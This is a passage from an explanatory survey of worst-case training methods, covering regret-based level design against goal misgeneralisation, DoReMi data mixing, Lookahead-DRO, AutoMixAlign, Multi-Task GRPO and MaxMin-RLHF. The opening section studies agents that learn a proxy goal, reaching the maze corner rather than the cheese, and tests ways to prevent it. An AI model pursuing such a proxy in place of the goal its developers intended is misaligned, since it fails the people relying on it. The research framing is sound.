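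Their theory compares average return with the largest regret. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes and the highest possible return is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average return within 0.001 of the best, so training that gets only that close could produce such a mouse. But its regret could be nearly 1 in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and an adversary that looks for high regret would present that maze.

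The positive result holds because a single policy can be optimal in every level if the agent can see the whole level. The lowest possible value of the largest regret is then 0. A policy within 0.001 of that value falls short of optimal by at most 0.001 in each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet later. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because some regret may be unavoidable, as in the example with the two doors.

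Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, where the two goals require different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share that domain randomisation needed for the agent to pursue the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
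|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods. One, a form of prioritised level replay, samples random levels and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the corner environment, every regret-based method worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The researchers also ran ACCEL with exact regret, which they calculated by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. This version worked in all three environments even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

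Estimated regret was less reliable. In the environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance. The best recorded return was therefore probably far below the best possible one, which made the estimated regret too low.

The adversary can also only use levels it can find. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that maximin on plain return can still lead to the wrong goal when even the best policy earns little in some levels, a problem similar to a minimax adversary choosing blocked mazes.

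Training on regret did not appear to hurt performance much in ordinary levels. In both cheese environments, every method kept high returns when the goals agreed, although the regret-based runs took about 80 minutes instead of 40. When the researchers tested individual agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions, some agents with good overall results still failed at particular positions.

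The approach also needs a reward that is correct in rare situations, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something. The experiments used small grid worlds, so they provide little evidence about how well the approach would work for a much more capable system.

No direct follow-up on goal misgeneralisation seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other researchers are working on the two parts of the method that failed here. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to improve estimates of regret. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to write both the environments and the agents' policies, which could widen the range of levels an adversary can find.

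## Choosing training data for the domain that lags furthest behind

Developers train a language model on a mixture of domains, such as web pages, books and computer code, and must decide how much of each to include. If they choose the mixture to help the domain with the highest loss, they face the same problem as with the blocked maze, because some text is hard to predict however good the model is. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by comparing each domain's loss with a reference model's loss on that domain, much as regret compares an agent's return with the best achievable one.

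### Why the highest loss is the wrong target

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token in advance. On random digits, the average loss can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.3, because no model can do better than give each digit a 10% chance. Every kind of text has its own minimum, called its entropy. Researchers often report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it is at least 10 for random digits.

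Suppose a model has the following losses on two domains:

| Domain | Model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Noisy web text | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Minimax on the raw loss puts all the weight on the web text, where there may be nothing left to learn. In a blog post also called *DoReMi*, Xie (2023) warned that using the raw loss "would just upweight the most noisy data". Minimax on excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the reference model's, puts the weight on code instead, where the reference model's lower loss shows that improvement is possible.

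Excess loss can also mislead when the reference model is weak. If a better reference model could reach a loss of 2.5 on the web text, the true gap there is 0.5, and the method underweights the domain with the most room for improvement. Regret estimates have the same weakness when the agent has never done well on a level.

Xie and colleagues tested both objectives on The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. They used each objective to choose a mixture, then trained a model with 280 million parameters on each mixture.

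| How the mixture was chosen | Loss on worst domain | Average loss | Domains improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's default | 2.39 | 2.32 | – |
| Minimax on raw loss | 2.66 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Minimax on excess loss | 2.19 | 2.13 | 22 |

Minimax on the raw loss made even the worst domain worse.

### How DoReMi sets the mixture

DoReMi trains three models:

1. It trains a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture.
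2. It trains a second small model, the proxy, with the group DRO algorithm, treating each domain as a group and using excess loss in place of loss. The weight of a domain rises when the proxy lags behind the reference model there. Any token on which the proxy does better than the reference model counts as zero.
3. It averages each domain's weight over the whole of the proxy's training, discards the proxy, and trains a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in those proportions.

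In the main experiment, the two small models had 280 million parameters each and the large one had 8 billion. Average accuracy on five tasks, mostly question answering, rose from 20.0% with The Pile's default mixture to 26.6% with DoReMi's. The DoReMi model also matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, which Xie and colleagues describe as 2.6 times faster. Training the small models took 8% as much computation as a full run of the large one, so a developer who has to find the weights first gets a speed-up closer to 2.2 times.

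The loss fell on all 22 domains, although 13 of them got a smaller share of the data. The table shows four domains.

| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share | Loss, default | Loss, DoReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1.66 | 1.35 |
| StackExchange | 9.3% | 1.5% | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% | 1.60 | 1.46 |

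This result doesn't hold at every model size. When all three models were the same size, DoReMi improved all 22 domains at 280 million parameters, but 15 at 510 million, 17 at 760 million and 19 at 1 billion.

The proxy is the only model trained on the worst-case objective, and it did badly at larger sizes. With 1 billion parameters, it was worse than an ordinary model of the same size on every domain, but the domain weights it produced were still useful. DoReMi therefore uses minimax to choose data and trains the final model on an ordinary average loss.

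### How a domain can improve with less data

Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text, and that very unpredictable text is close to the roughly equal odds an untrained model gives every token. The training mix can therefore include less of both kinds and more of the domains in between, and what the model learns from those domains may also help it with the rest.

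They illustrate the first part with a small example. Each of three domains uses the same three tokens with different fixed probabilities, and a model has to estimate those probabilities. It starts by assuming that all three tokens are equally likely, and this guess counts as much as one observed token. After n tokens from a domain, the expected squared error is

(nH + Δ) / (n + 1)²

where Δ is the squared error of the starting guess and H measures how unpredictable the domain is. Suppose the budget is 30 tokens.

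| Token probabilities | Error with 10 tokens | New number of tokens | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0055 | 12 | 0.0039 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.0397 | 18 | 0.0235 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.0551 | 0 | 0 |

All three errors fall. The third domain does best with no data because the starting guess was exactly right, and a small sample can only make it worse. A starting guess is unlikely to be exactly right for real text, but the example shows that an even split can waste data without any domain benefiting.

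### Dependence on the tokeniser and the reference model

DoReMi's weights don't transfer well to other set-ups. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 billion parameters on The Pile using a different tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of DoReMi's 256,000. Average perplexity was 0.7% worse with DoReMi's published weights than with The Pile's default weights, but 2.6% better than the default with weights recalculated for the new tokeniser. It is still unclear why the tokeniser matters so much.

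The size of the proxy model matters too. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a proxy with 280 million parameters gave 61% of the weight to Pile-CC and 10% to OpenWebText2, both sets of web pages. A proxy with 1 billion parameters gave them 12% and 33%. The final model's accuracy was 26.6% with the smaller proxy's weights and 22.4% with the larger proxy's.

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) found in *DoGE* that DoReMi's domain weights also depend on how long its small models are trained. They trained the small models for 10,000 steps and for 50,000 on a dataset with seven domains. The two sets of weights differed by an average of 8 percentage points per domain, which is large when the average weight is 14%. The shorter run's mixture did slightly worse than an even one on reasoning tasks, while the longer run's did better on most of them. Fan and colleagues also object to DoReMi's objective,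 because developers usually want a low average loss, whereas DoReMi trains its proxy to imitate the reference model.

Albalak and colleagues' own method needs no reference model. It samples a domain more often when its current raw loss is high, and its final perplexity was 2.4% lower than with the recalculated DoReMi weights. This result can be reconciled with the case against raw loss, because the method only shifts the mixture towards difficult domains and never gives all the weight to one. Its mixture ended up closer to even than The Pile's default. Among the methods compared, it had the best perplexity on nine domains and the worst on four. DoReMi was best on three and worst on two, a narrower spread that fits its worst-case objective.

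### Looking ahead before choosing a task

*Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021), which predates DoReMi by two years, describes two ways group DRO can fail when each task is treated as a group. If one task is much harder than the rest, training can get stuck on it and neglect the others. If two tasks conflict, so that training on one makes the model worse at the other (negative transfer), the weight can swing back and forth between them. Both failures occur because the algorithm uses the current losses without accounting for how a training step would change them.

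Their remedy, Lookahead-DRO, estimates the loss on task i after a small training step on task j as

current loss on i − λ × (gradient of i · gradient of j)

where λ is the size of the step. The product of the gradients is positive if training on j helps i and negative if it hurts. The algorithm chooses the task weights that make the highest predicted loss as low as possible. If several choices tie, it picks the most even one. Suppose the hardest task is stuck at a loss of 3.0 whatever the model trains on. Group DRO gives that task all the weight, but under Lookahead-DRO every choice ties at 3.0, so the weights are even and the other tasks keep improving.

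Michel and colleagues tested the method on 20 image classification tasks. Its accuracy on the worst task was about the same as group DRO's, and it avoided group DRO's loss of average accuracy. They compared the checkpoints that scored best on the test set, which makes the scores optimistic, and the differences between methods were smaller for larger models.

They then trained language models on 39 languages. Some languages are inherently harder to predict, so the researchers also measured how much higher the shared model's perplexity was than that of a model trained on one language alone.

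| Method | Average perplexity | Highest perplexity | Average gap to one-language model | Largest gap to one-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Group DRO on raw loss | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |
| One-language models | 10.6 | 25.3 | 0% | 0% |

Group DRO on the raw loss had the lowest maximum perplexity but the largest gap to a one-language model. It trained too much on languages that are hard for any model and too little on easier ones, where it could have done far better. Using excess loss reversed that ranking but required training 39 extra models. Lookahead-DRO didn't need those models and had the best averages. However, its largest gap was only slightly smaller than the even mixture's, and its highest perplexity was the worst in the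 table, so these results support using it more to improve the average than to help the weakest language.

### Predicting the effect of each domain

Later methods for choosing pretraining data still predict how domains affect one another but have mostly dropped the worst-case objective. Fan and colleagues' method, DoGE, gives a domain more weight when a training step on it would reduce the average loss across all domains. For a model with 684 million parameters, DoGE raised average accuracy on six reasoning tasks by 1.7 points compared with training on an even mixture of domains.

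In *Aioli* (2024, revised April 2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues compared several methods of this kind, including DoReMi and DoGE. None consistently beat an even mixture, and some were up to 6.9 perplexity points worse. Chen and colleagues traced the failures to the way each method estimates how training on one domain affects the loss in another. DoReMi's rule amounts to assuming that training on a domain helps only that domain. Its weights adjust only after the losses have changed.

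The paper's own method, also called Aioli, estimates these effects from the losses and mixtures earlier in the same run, so it needs no extra training runs. It then adjusts the mixture to lower the average loss. In tests with 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of domains, it beat an even mixture every time, by an average of 0.27 perplexity points. Aioli can also adjust a mixture that another method chose using a shorter run, and this improved the result in 28 of 30 cases. These are small models, and a lower average loss doesn't guarantee a lower loss on the worst domain.

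### Measuring a generalist against specialists

DoReMi's reference model is itself a generalist, trained on every domain. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, set a higher standard by training a separate specialist for each task. Their method applies to a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. It records each specialist's loss on every example in its own dataset, then trains a generalist to minimise

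max over tasks of the average of max(generalist's loss − specialist's loss, 0)

The inner maximum applies to each example separately, so doing better than the specialist on one example can't make up for doing worse on another. If the differences on two examples are 0.4 and −0.4, their average is 0, but this rule counts the −0.4 as 0 and gives 0.2.

One variant, AMA-R, draws equally from every task and gives lagging tasks more weight in the loss. The other, AMA-S, changes how often it draws from each task instead, which wastes less computation when the weights are very uneven. Corrado and colleagues compared the two on a safety dataset of 10,000 examples and ten copies of a 250-example coding dataset, counting all eleven as separate tasks. In one pass, AMA-R drew only about 1,136 safety examples, and the share of non-toxic responses peaked at 90%. AMA-S drew more safety examples, and the share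 reached almost 100%.

The largest experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness (measured by IFEval and AlpacaEval), coding (MBPP and HumanEval) and harmlessness (Toxigen). The first row shows the best specialist's score on each benchmark.

| | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 43.4 | 16.1 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 53.8 |
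| All data pooled | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 54.9 | 99.9 | 50.9 |
| Equal sampling of tasks | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 37.8 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 42.7 | 12.3 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 96.7 | 51.5 |
| AMA-R | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 95.9 | 54.4 |
| AMA-S | 43.6 | 13.0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 99.8 | 53.2 |

Corrado and colleagues report that AMA-R improves the average score by up to 9.42 points over equal sampling, which did badly at coding. The improvement over pooling the data is 3.4 points. Training the specialists takes as many updates as training the generalist, so the method requires about twice as many updates as an ordinary run.

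Whether AutoMixAlign reduced the largest shortfall depends on the scale. Measured in points, AMA-S scores at most 3.7 below the best specialist, parameter averaging 3.8 and AMA-R 4.1, so the methods are nearly equal. Measured as a share of the specialist's score, AMA-R's lowest result is 95.9%, compared with 81.2% for AMA-S and 76.5% for parameter averaging. AutoMixAlign minimises gaps in training loss, which don't translate directly into gaps on either scale.

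AMA-R also beat the best specialist on three of the five benchmarks, although its objective does not reward a loss below the specialist's. Specialists are therefore not an upper limit, since data for one task can help with another. A program that sent each benchmark to its best specialist would average 53.8, slightly less than AMA-R. With Michel and colleagues' 39 languages, by contrast, a program that picked the right one-language model would do much better than the best shared model, whose average perplexity was more than twice as high. The two experiments differ in many ways, but sharing is probably easier when a pretrained model has to learn three tasks than when one network has to learn 39 languages from scratch.

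## Reinforcement learning on a language model's worst task

DoReMi and AutoMixAlign use the model's loss on each domain or task to decide which needs more weight. Loss is an unreliable guide in the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches language models to solve maths problems and puzzles, because a task the model always fails can have the same loss as one it has mastered. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts worst-case training to this setting. In its three main experiments, accuracy on the worst task was 6 to 13 points higher than with a strong standard method, though accuracy on easier tasks was sometimes lower.

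### How GRPO scores an answer

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model write several answers to each question. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an advantage:

(its reward − the mean reward of all the answers) / the standard deviation of the rewards

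Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58. If all four are right or all wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The "group" in GRPO is this set of answers, not a group of examples as in group DRO.

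### Two faults in a mixture of tasks

Ramesh and colleagues worked mainly with three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In Zebra puzzles, it uses a list of clues to match people with their properties. In ARC, it sees three examples of a rule that transforms a string of symbols, then applies the rule to a new string.

The first problem, common with average objectives, is that ordinary GRPO did well on the easy task, Countdown, but lagged on ARC and Zebra.

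The second comes from questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, which give no gradient. They are much more common in ARC than in Zebra. Suppose 80% of ARC questions and 20% of Countdown questions have no gradient. A batch with 50 of each then contains 10 useful ARC questions and 40 useful Countdown ones, so ARC supplies a fifth of the useful questions instead of half. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, discards the questions with no gradient and draws more, which fills the batch but leaves its mixture skewed.

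These questions also make the loss that group DRO relies on less informative. GRPO's objective can be zero both for a task where every answer is wrong and for one where every answer is right, so an algorithm that weights tasks by this loss can give both the same weight, even though only the first needs more training.

### Collapse onto one task at a time

The natural fix is to compute the weights from the rewards. In the simplest version, each task has a number that rises while the task's reward is below the weighted average and falls while it is above. The task's weight is proportional to the exponential of that number.

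When Ramesh and colleagues tried this on the three puzzles, the weight of the worst task rose quickly towards 1 and stayed there until another task became worse, and then that task took nearly all the weight. With three tasks, a lead of 4 over both of the others gives one task 96% of the weight. Countdown got almost no training after the early steps. The run ended with a low average accuracy and low accuracy on its worst task, which strict worst-task training is meant to improve.

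The researchers had a softer goal in mind, which was to get the highest average reward while keeping the gap between any two tasks below a limit ε. They relax this to

max over models of min over weights of [Σ zₖJₖ + ε × Ω(z)]

Jₖ is the reward on task k, zₖ is its weight, and Ω(z) is the share of the weight that has moved away from an even split. Moving weight from one task to the worst task now lowers the total only if their rewards differ by more than ε. The inner minimum is therefore the average reward after capping each task's reward at ε above the lowest. With rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, this capped average is 0.3 when ε is 0, about 0.43 when ε is 0.2, and the uncapped average of 0.6 once ε reaches 0.6. Like CVaR, this rule lies between the average and the minimum.

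### Counting improvement as well as reward

The algorithm that Ramesh and colleagues actually run replaces ε with a different control. It gives more weight to tasks with a low value of

improvement + λ × reward

where improvement is the change in the task's GRPO objective after the latest training step. Suppose one task has a reward of 0.3 and has just improved by 0.05, while another has a reward of 0.4 and is stuck. With λ = 0.2, their values are 0.11 and 0.08, so weight moves to the stuck task although its reward is higher. With λ = 1.2, the values are 0.41 and 0.48, and weight moves to the task with the lower reward. A large λ therefore brings the method close to strict worst-task training, and a small one spreads effort towards whatever is improving slowly.

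Neither term measures how much the model could still learn, which is what excess loss is meant to measure. A task that no model could solve would have a low reward and no improvement, so it would presumably keep receiving weight, much like the blocked maze.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group maths questions by how often the model currently solves them and weight the groups by their GRPO loss, the signal that Ramesh and colleagues reject. The signal's ambiguity may do less harm here, and could even help, because a question the model never solves doesn't produce a large loss. The weight moved towards questions at the edge of the model's ability. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO, depending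 on model size. These are average gains and don't show how the worst group did.

### Keeping the intended shares

A weight of 50% is of little use if most of the task's questions have no gradient. Multi-Task GRPO therefore builds each batch with a sampler that enforces the weights after filtering:

1. It decides how many useful questions the batch should contain from each task.
2. It draws three times as many questions as the batch needs, and draws more from tasks where it expects to discard more.
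3. It discards the questions with no gradient and counts what is left.
4. If a task is short, it draws again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

In the earlier example, the sampler would multiply ARC's share of the draw by 5 and Countdown's by 1.25. It would then draw four ARC questions for each Countdown question, and the useful questions would split evenly between the two tasks. The sampler never multiplies a task's share by more than 5, so a task where nearly every question is useless can still end up with too few useful ones.

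### Three puzzles

The first experiment trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on medium-difficulty versions of the three puzzles. The table separates the two remedies.

| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with new weights only (λ = 0.25) | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the sampler only, equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

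Multi-Task GRPO, which combines the two, reached 58.8% on its worst task with λ = 0.25. Ramesh and colleagues report that its average accuracy was no lower than that of the baselines.

Without the sampler, the new weights lowered average accuracy by 8 points. They gave ARC about 80% of the weight on average, but ARC made up only about 45% of the useful questions. The sampler with equal weights had the highest average accuracy in the table. Most of the 28-point gain over GRPO doesn't depend on a worst-case objective, because DAPO already achieves 22 of those points and adjusting the weights adds only about 4 to what the sampler achieves with equal weights.

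Multi-Task GRPO took 10% longer per step than DAPO because of the extra draws, but it reached 50% accuracy on the worst task in 39 hours, compared with 98 for DAPO. After 80 hours, its worst-task accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 43.2% for DAPO, while their average accuracies were almost the same, at 60.6% and 59.4%.

A simpler way to prevent collapse is to keep pulling the weights back towards an even split. On these three puzzles, a strong pull gave worst-task accuracy similar to the improvement term's and a higher average. The extra accuracy came mainly from Countdown, while the improvement term did better on ARC.

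### Nine tasks, and which of them lost

The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle as nine separate tasks. Scores were lowest on the hard Zebra puzzles. With λ = 1.2, Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% on its worst task, which was 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO.

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.2 consistently raised worst-task accuracy and lowered average accuracy. With λ at 0.1 or 0.3, accuracy was lower than under DAPO on the easy puzzles and higher on the hard ones. With larger values, accuracy improved most on the hard Zebra puzzles, and improved less or fell on the other tasks.

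Ramesh and colleagues also report the average relative change from DAPO, which was highest at λ = 0.1. This measure gives more weight to gains on weak tasks. If a hard task rises from 30% to 36% and an easy one falls from 90% to 84%, average accuracy stays the same, but the relative changes are +20% and about −7%, which average nearly +7%. The measure can therefore be positive even when average accuracy falls.

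With nine tasks, the simple pull towards an even split was no longer enough. A moderate pull beat the baselines on the worst task but did not beat Multi-Task GRPO at its higher settings. A strong pull did worse than DAPO.

The researchers also tried training on one family of puzzles at a time, in two orders, using both GRPO and DAPO, with 240 steps per family. The best of the four runs reached 41.1% on its worst task, 5 points below joint training with λ = 1.2. Accuracy on earlier families fell once training moved to the next one, by an amount that depended on the order.

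Sequential training doesn't always do worse. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compared it with mixed training on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one set of results, compared with training on a single task, ordinary mixed training scored 0.4 to 5.3 points lower on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning in stages scored higher on five. The mixed training had no worst-task objective, so these results don't contradict the nine-task experiment, but they are a reason not to assume that sequential training always leads to forgetting.

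### A larger model and more varied tasks

The nine tasks come from only three families, so they are not very diverse. The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition maths, ARC, and questions in chemistry and physics. The model did worst on ARC.

| Method | Worst task |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.0% |
| DAPO | 25.0% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Multi-Task GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 37.6% |

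The gain over DAPO was 12.6 points, twice the gain in the other experiments. The higher λ again lowered the average. Ramesh and colleagues also trained OLMo-3, another 7-billion-parameter model, on questions from four sciences. It reached 45.8% on its worst science, more than any baseline. They compared each method at the step where its worst-task accuracy peaked. This makes every score optimistic, but it probably favours the baselines, since several of them declined afterwards.

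Worst-task accuracy was highest with λ = 0.25 on the mixture of three puzzles, 1.2 on the mixture of nine and 0.2 on the varied tasks, so a developer will probably have to tune λ for a new mixture.

### How much tasks interfere with each other

When a model does worse on an easy puzzle under Multi-Task GRPO than under DAPO, it has also trained on fewer questions of that type, which could explain the loss without negative transfer. Other studies have looked for interference between tasks more directly, with mixed results.

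Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured the size of each task's gradient. They drew questions from every task equally often, yet the squared size of the gradient was up to 15 times larger for writing code than for maths problems. Among three maths datasets, it was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for the others, which in effect gives arithmetic a learning rate almost six times higher.

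Larger gradients did not reliably mean that the model had more to learn, which would have made them harmless or even useful. Code had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest after the first half of training. When Wu and colleagues drew more questions from tasks with larger gradients, in three models and two mixtures of tasks, average accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. Question length, training reward and the size of the advantages did not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks.

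This affects Multi-Task GRPO because its sampler equalises the number of useful questions, not the size of their gradients. A task with half the useful questions may still have much less than half the influence on an update. The changing weights should partly correct this, since a task that falls behind for any reason gains weight.

Rewards can also conflict within a single task. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained models to answer maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. One 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with 53.5% accuracy when trained only for accuracy, and 35.9% when trained on the sum of all three rewards.

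They explain such losses by the covariance between the total score and the score on each objective. A small training step improves an objective if answers with a higher total also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose a model sometimes writes a long correct answer that scores 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.3 for clarity, and sometimes a short wrong one that scores 0, 1 and 1. The totals are 1.5 and 2, so training on the total makes the wrong answer more likely. The rule covers only one step at a time. On these maths problems the covariance was almost never negative, so the rule did not predict the fall in accuracy.

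The interference depended heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang found it in 19 of 30 runs, 18 of them on two Qwen2.5 models. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all the methods improved all three objectives together. One of the methods was a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which tries to reduce the largest weighted shortfall and so resembles minimax. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached an accuracy of about 44%, higher than with the plain sum, but its answers were several times longer than those from Lu and Jiang's proposed method.

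*Multi-Task GRPO* used Qwen2.5 models for its main experiments. Newer work with a Qwen3 model also found much less conflict between tasks. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model on five domains at once with ordinary GRPO, and also trained a separate specialist for each domain. The table gives one benchmark per domain.

| Domain | Benchmark | Specialist | Mixed training |
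|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using tools | BFCL v3 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The mixed model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks, and its largest shortfall was 2.3 points. It was trained for 1,000 steps across all five domains, compared with 400 for each specialist. When tasks are this compatible, a worst-task objective has little conflict to resolve, though it may still be needed to decide how much of each task to include. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) also found that reasoning domains tend to reinforce one another, but that with a fixed training budget, the proportions of the mixture directly affect performance in each domain.

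Ramesh and colleagues did not report results for models trained on a single task, so it is unclear whether 46.3% on the hard Zebra puzzles is close to the best a model of that size can do, or whether training the same model on eight other tasks still lowers the score.

### Tasks outside the mixture

These minimums come from a single model, whereas Agent57's scores came from a separate network for each game. But the test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions, so the results show more even competence at those tasks without showing that it extends to others. Ramesh and colleagues state that their method aims at robustness within the training mixture, and they leave tasks outside it to future work. They also note that the method needs rewards that a program can verify, and that how it would behave without them is an open question.

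As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested Multi-Task GRPO on tasks outside its training set, but studies of ordinary multi-task training offer related evidence. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent on two tasks, one requiring deep searches and the other wide ones, and balanced the amount of text from each. This agent did better on unfamiliar tasks than one that had learned from separate specialists, although the two performed similarly on the training tasks. In *Vero* (2026), which covers reasoning about images, training on one category of task often failed to improve performance on the others or made it worse. Mixing all six categories prevented these declines, even with the same total number of examples.

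These results favour varied training, but they don't show that the worst task is the right one to emphasise. Training on some tasks does little to improve a model on others. *Gym-V* (2026) trained each model on one category of visual puzzle and tested it on held-out puzzles from six categories. Training on geometry transferred least and slightly lowered scores on algorithmic puzzles, possibly because geometry puzzles reward reading off an answer instead of working through the steps. If geometry were the weakest task in a mixture, a worst-task objective would increase its share of the training.

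*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses training tasks by how much they help the others. In its experiments, training on questions about tables raised accuracy on predicting what programs do by 14.6 points, while the same amount of maths training raised it by 5.0. The method tracks the direction of each domain's gradient and samples more often from domains whose direction agrees with the rest. It also gives some weight to how much the model is currently learning from each domain. It uses the same kind of information as Lookahead-DRO, but aims for a high average.

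With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and six domains, the method raised average accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 31.8% for random sampling. It drew fewer maths and code problems than random sampling did, but average scores on most maths and code benchmarks still rose slightly. The lowest score, on a version of ARC, was 1.4% with the new method and 1.0% with random sampling, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues cite Multi-Task GRPO but did not compare their method with it. Their test benchmarks were new to the model but all belong to the six training domains.

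## Aligning a language model with its least satisfied users

Many answers that people want from a language model can't be checked by a program the way the answer to a Countdown puzzle can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model on their choices. People disagree, so the result depends on how the developer combines their judgments. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training the model for whichever group of people it currently satisfies least. In their tests this helped minorities with little harm to majorities, but the preferences came from software rather than human annotators.

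### How pooled preferences favour the majority

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. They then fit a reward model to the comparisons, which gives every answer a score r such that

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

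Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons to fit one reward model. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, and the other 20% prefer A only 20% of the time. The pooled preference for A is 76%, so the reward model scores A 1.15 above B. A reward model fitted to the smaller group alone would score A 1.39 below B. The pooled figure is 14 percentage points from the larger group's preference and 56 from the smaller group's.

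Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into what they call an impossibility result. They compare the reward a group gets from a model trained on pooled preferences with the reward it would get from a model trained for that group alone. They prove that the shortfall is at least some constant times

ε × (1 − the group's share of the feedback),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. In plain terms, a single reward model fitted to pooled preferences has to fail a group with distinctive preferences, and the guaranteed failure is larger for smaller groups. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. The last step of the proof appears to omit a square, so the correct bound is probably smaller, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

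If two groups want different answers to the same question, no single model can serve both groups as well as a separate model for each would. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a maximin model avoids the shortfall.

### Average and maximin on one question

Suppose a model can give one of two answers, which the two groups value as follows:

| Answer | Majority (90% of users) | Minority (10%) | Average | Lowest |
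|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Maximizing the average selects X, and maximin selects Y. Under Y, each member of the majority loses 0.4 and each member of the minority gains 0.5 relative to X, but nine times as many people lose as gain. Maximizing the average would select Y only if the minority made up more than 44% of users, whereas maximin selects Y however small the minority is.

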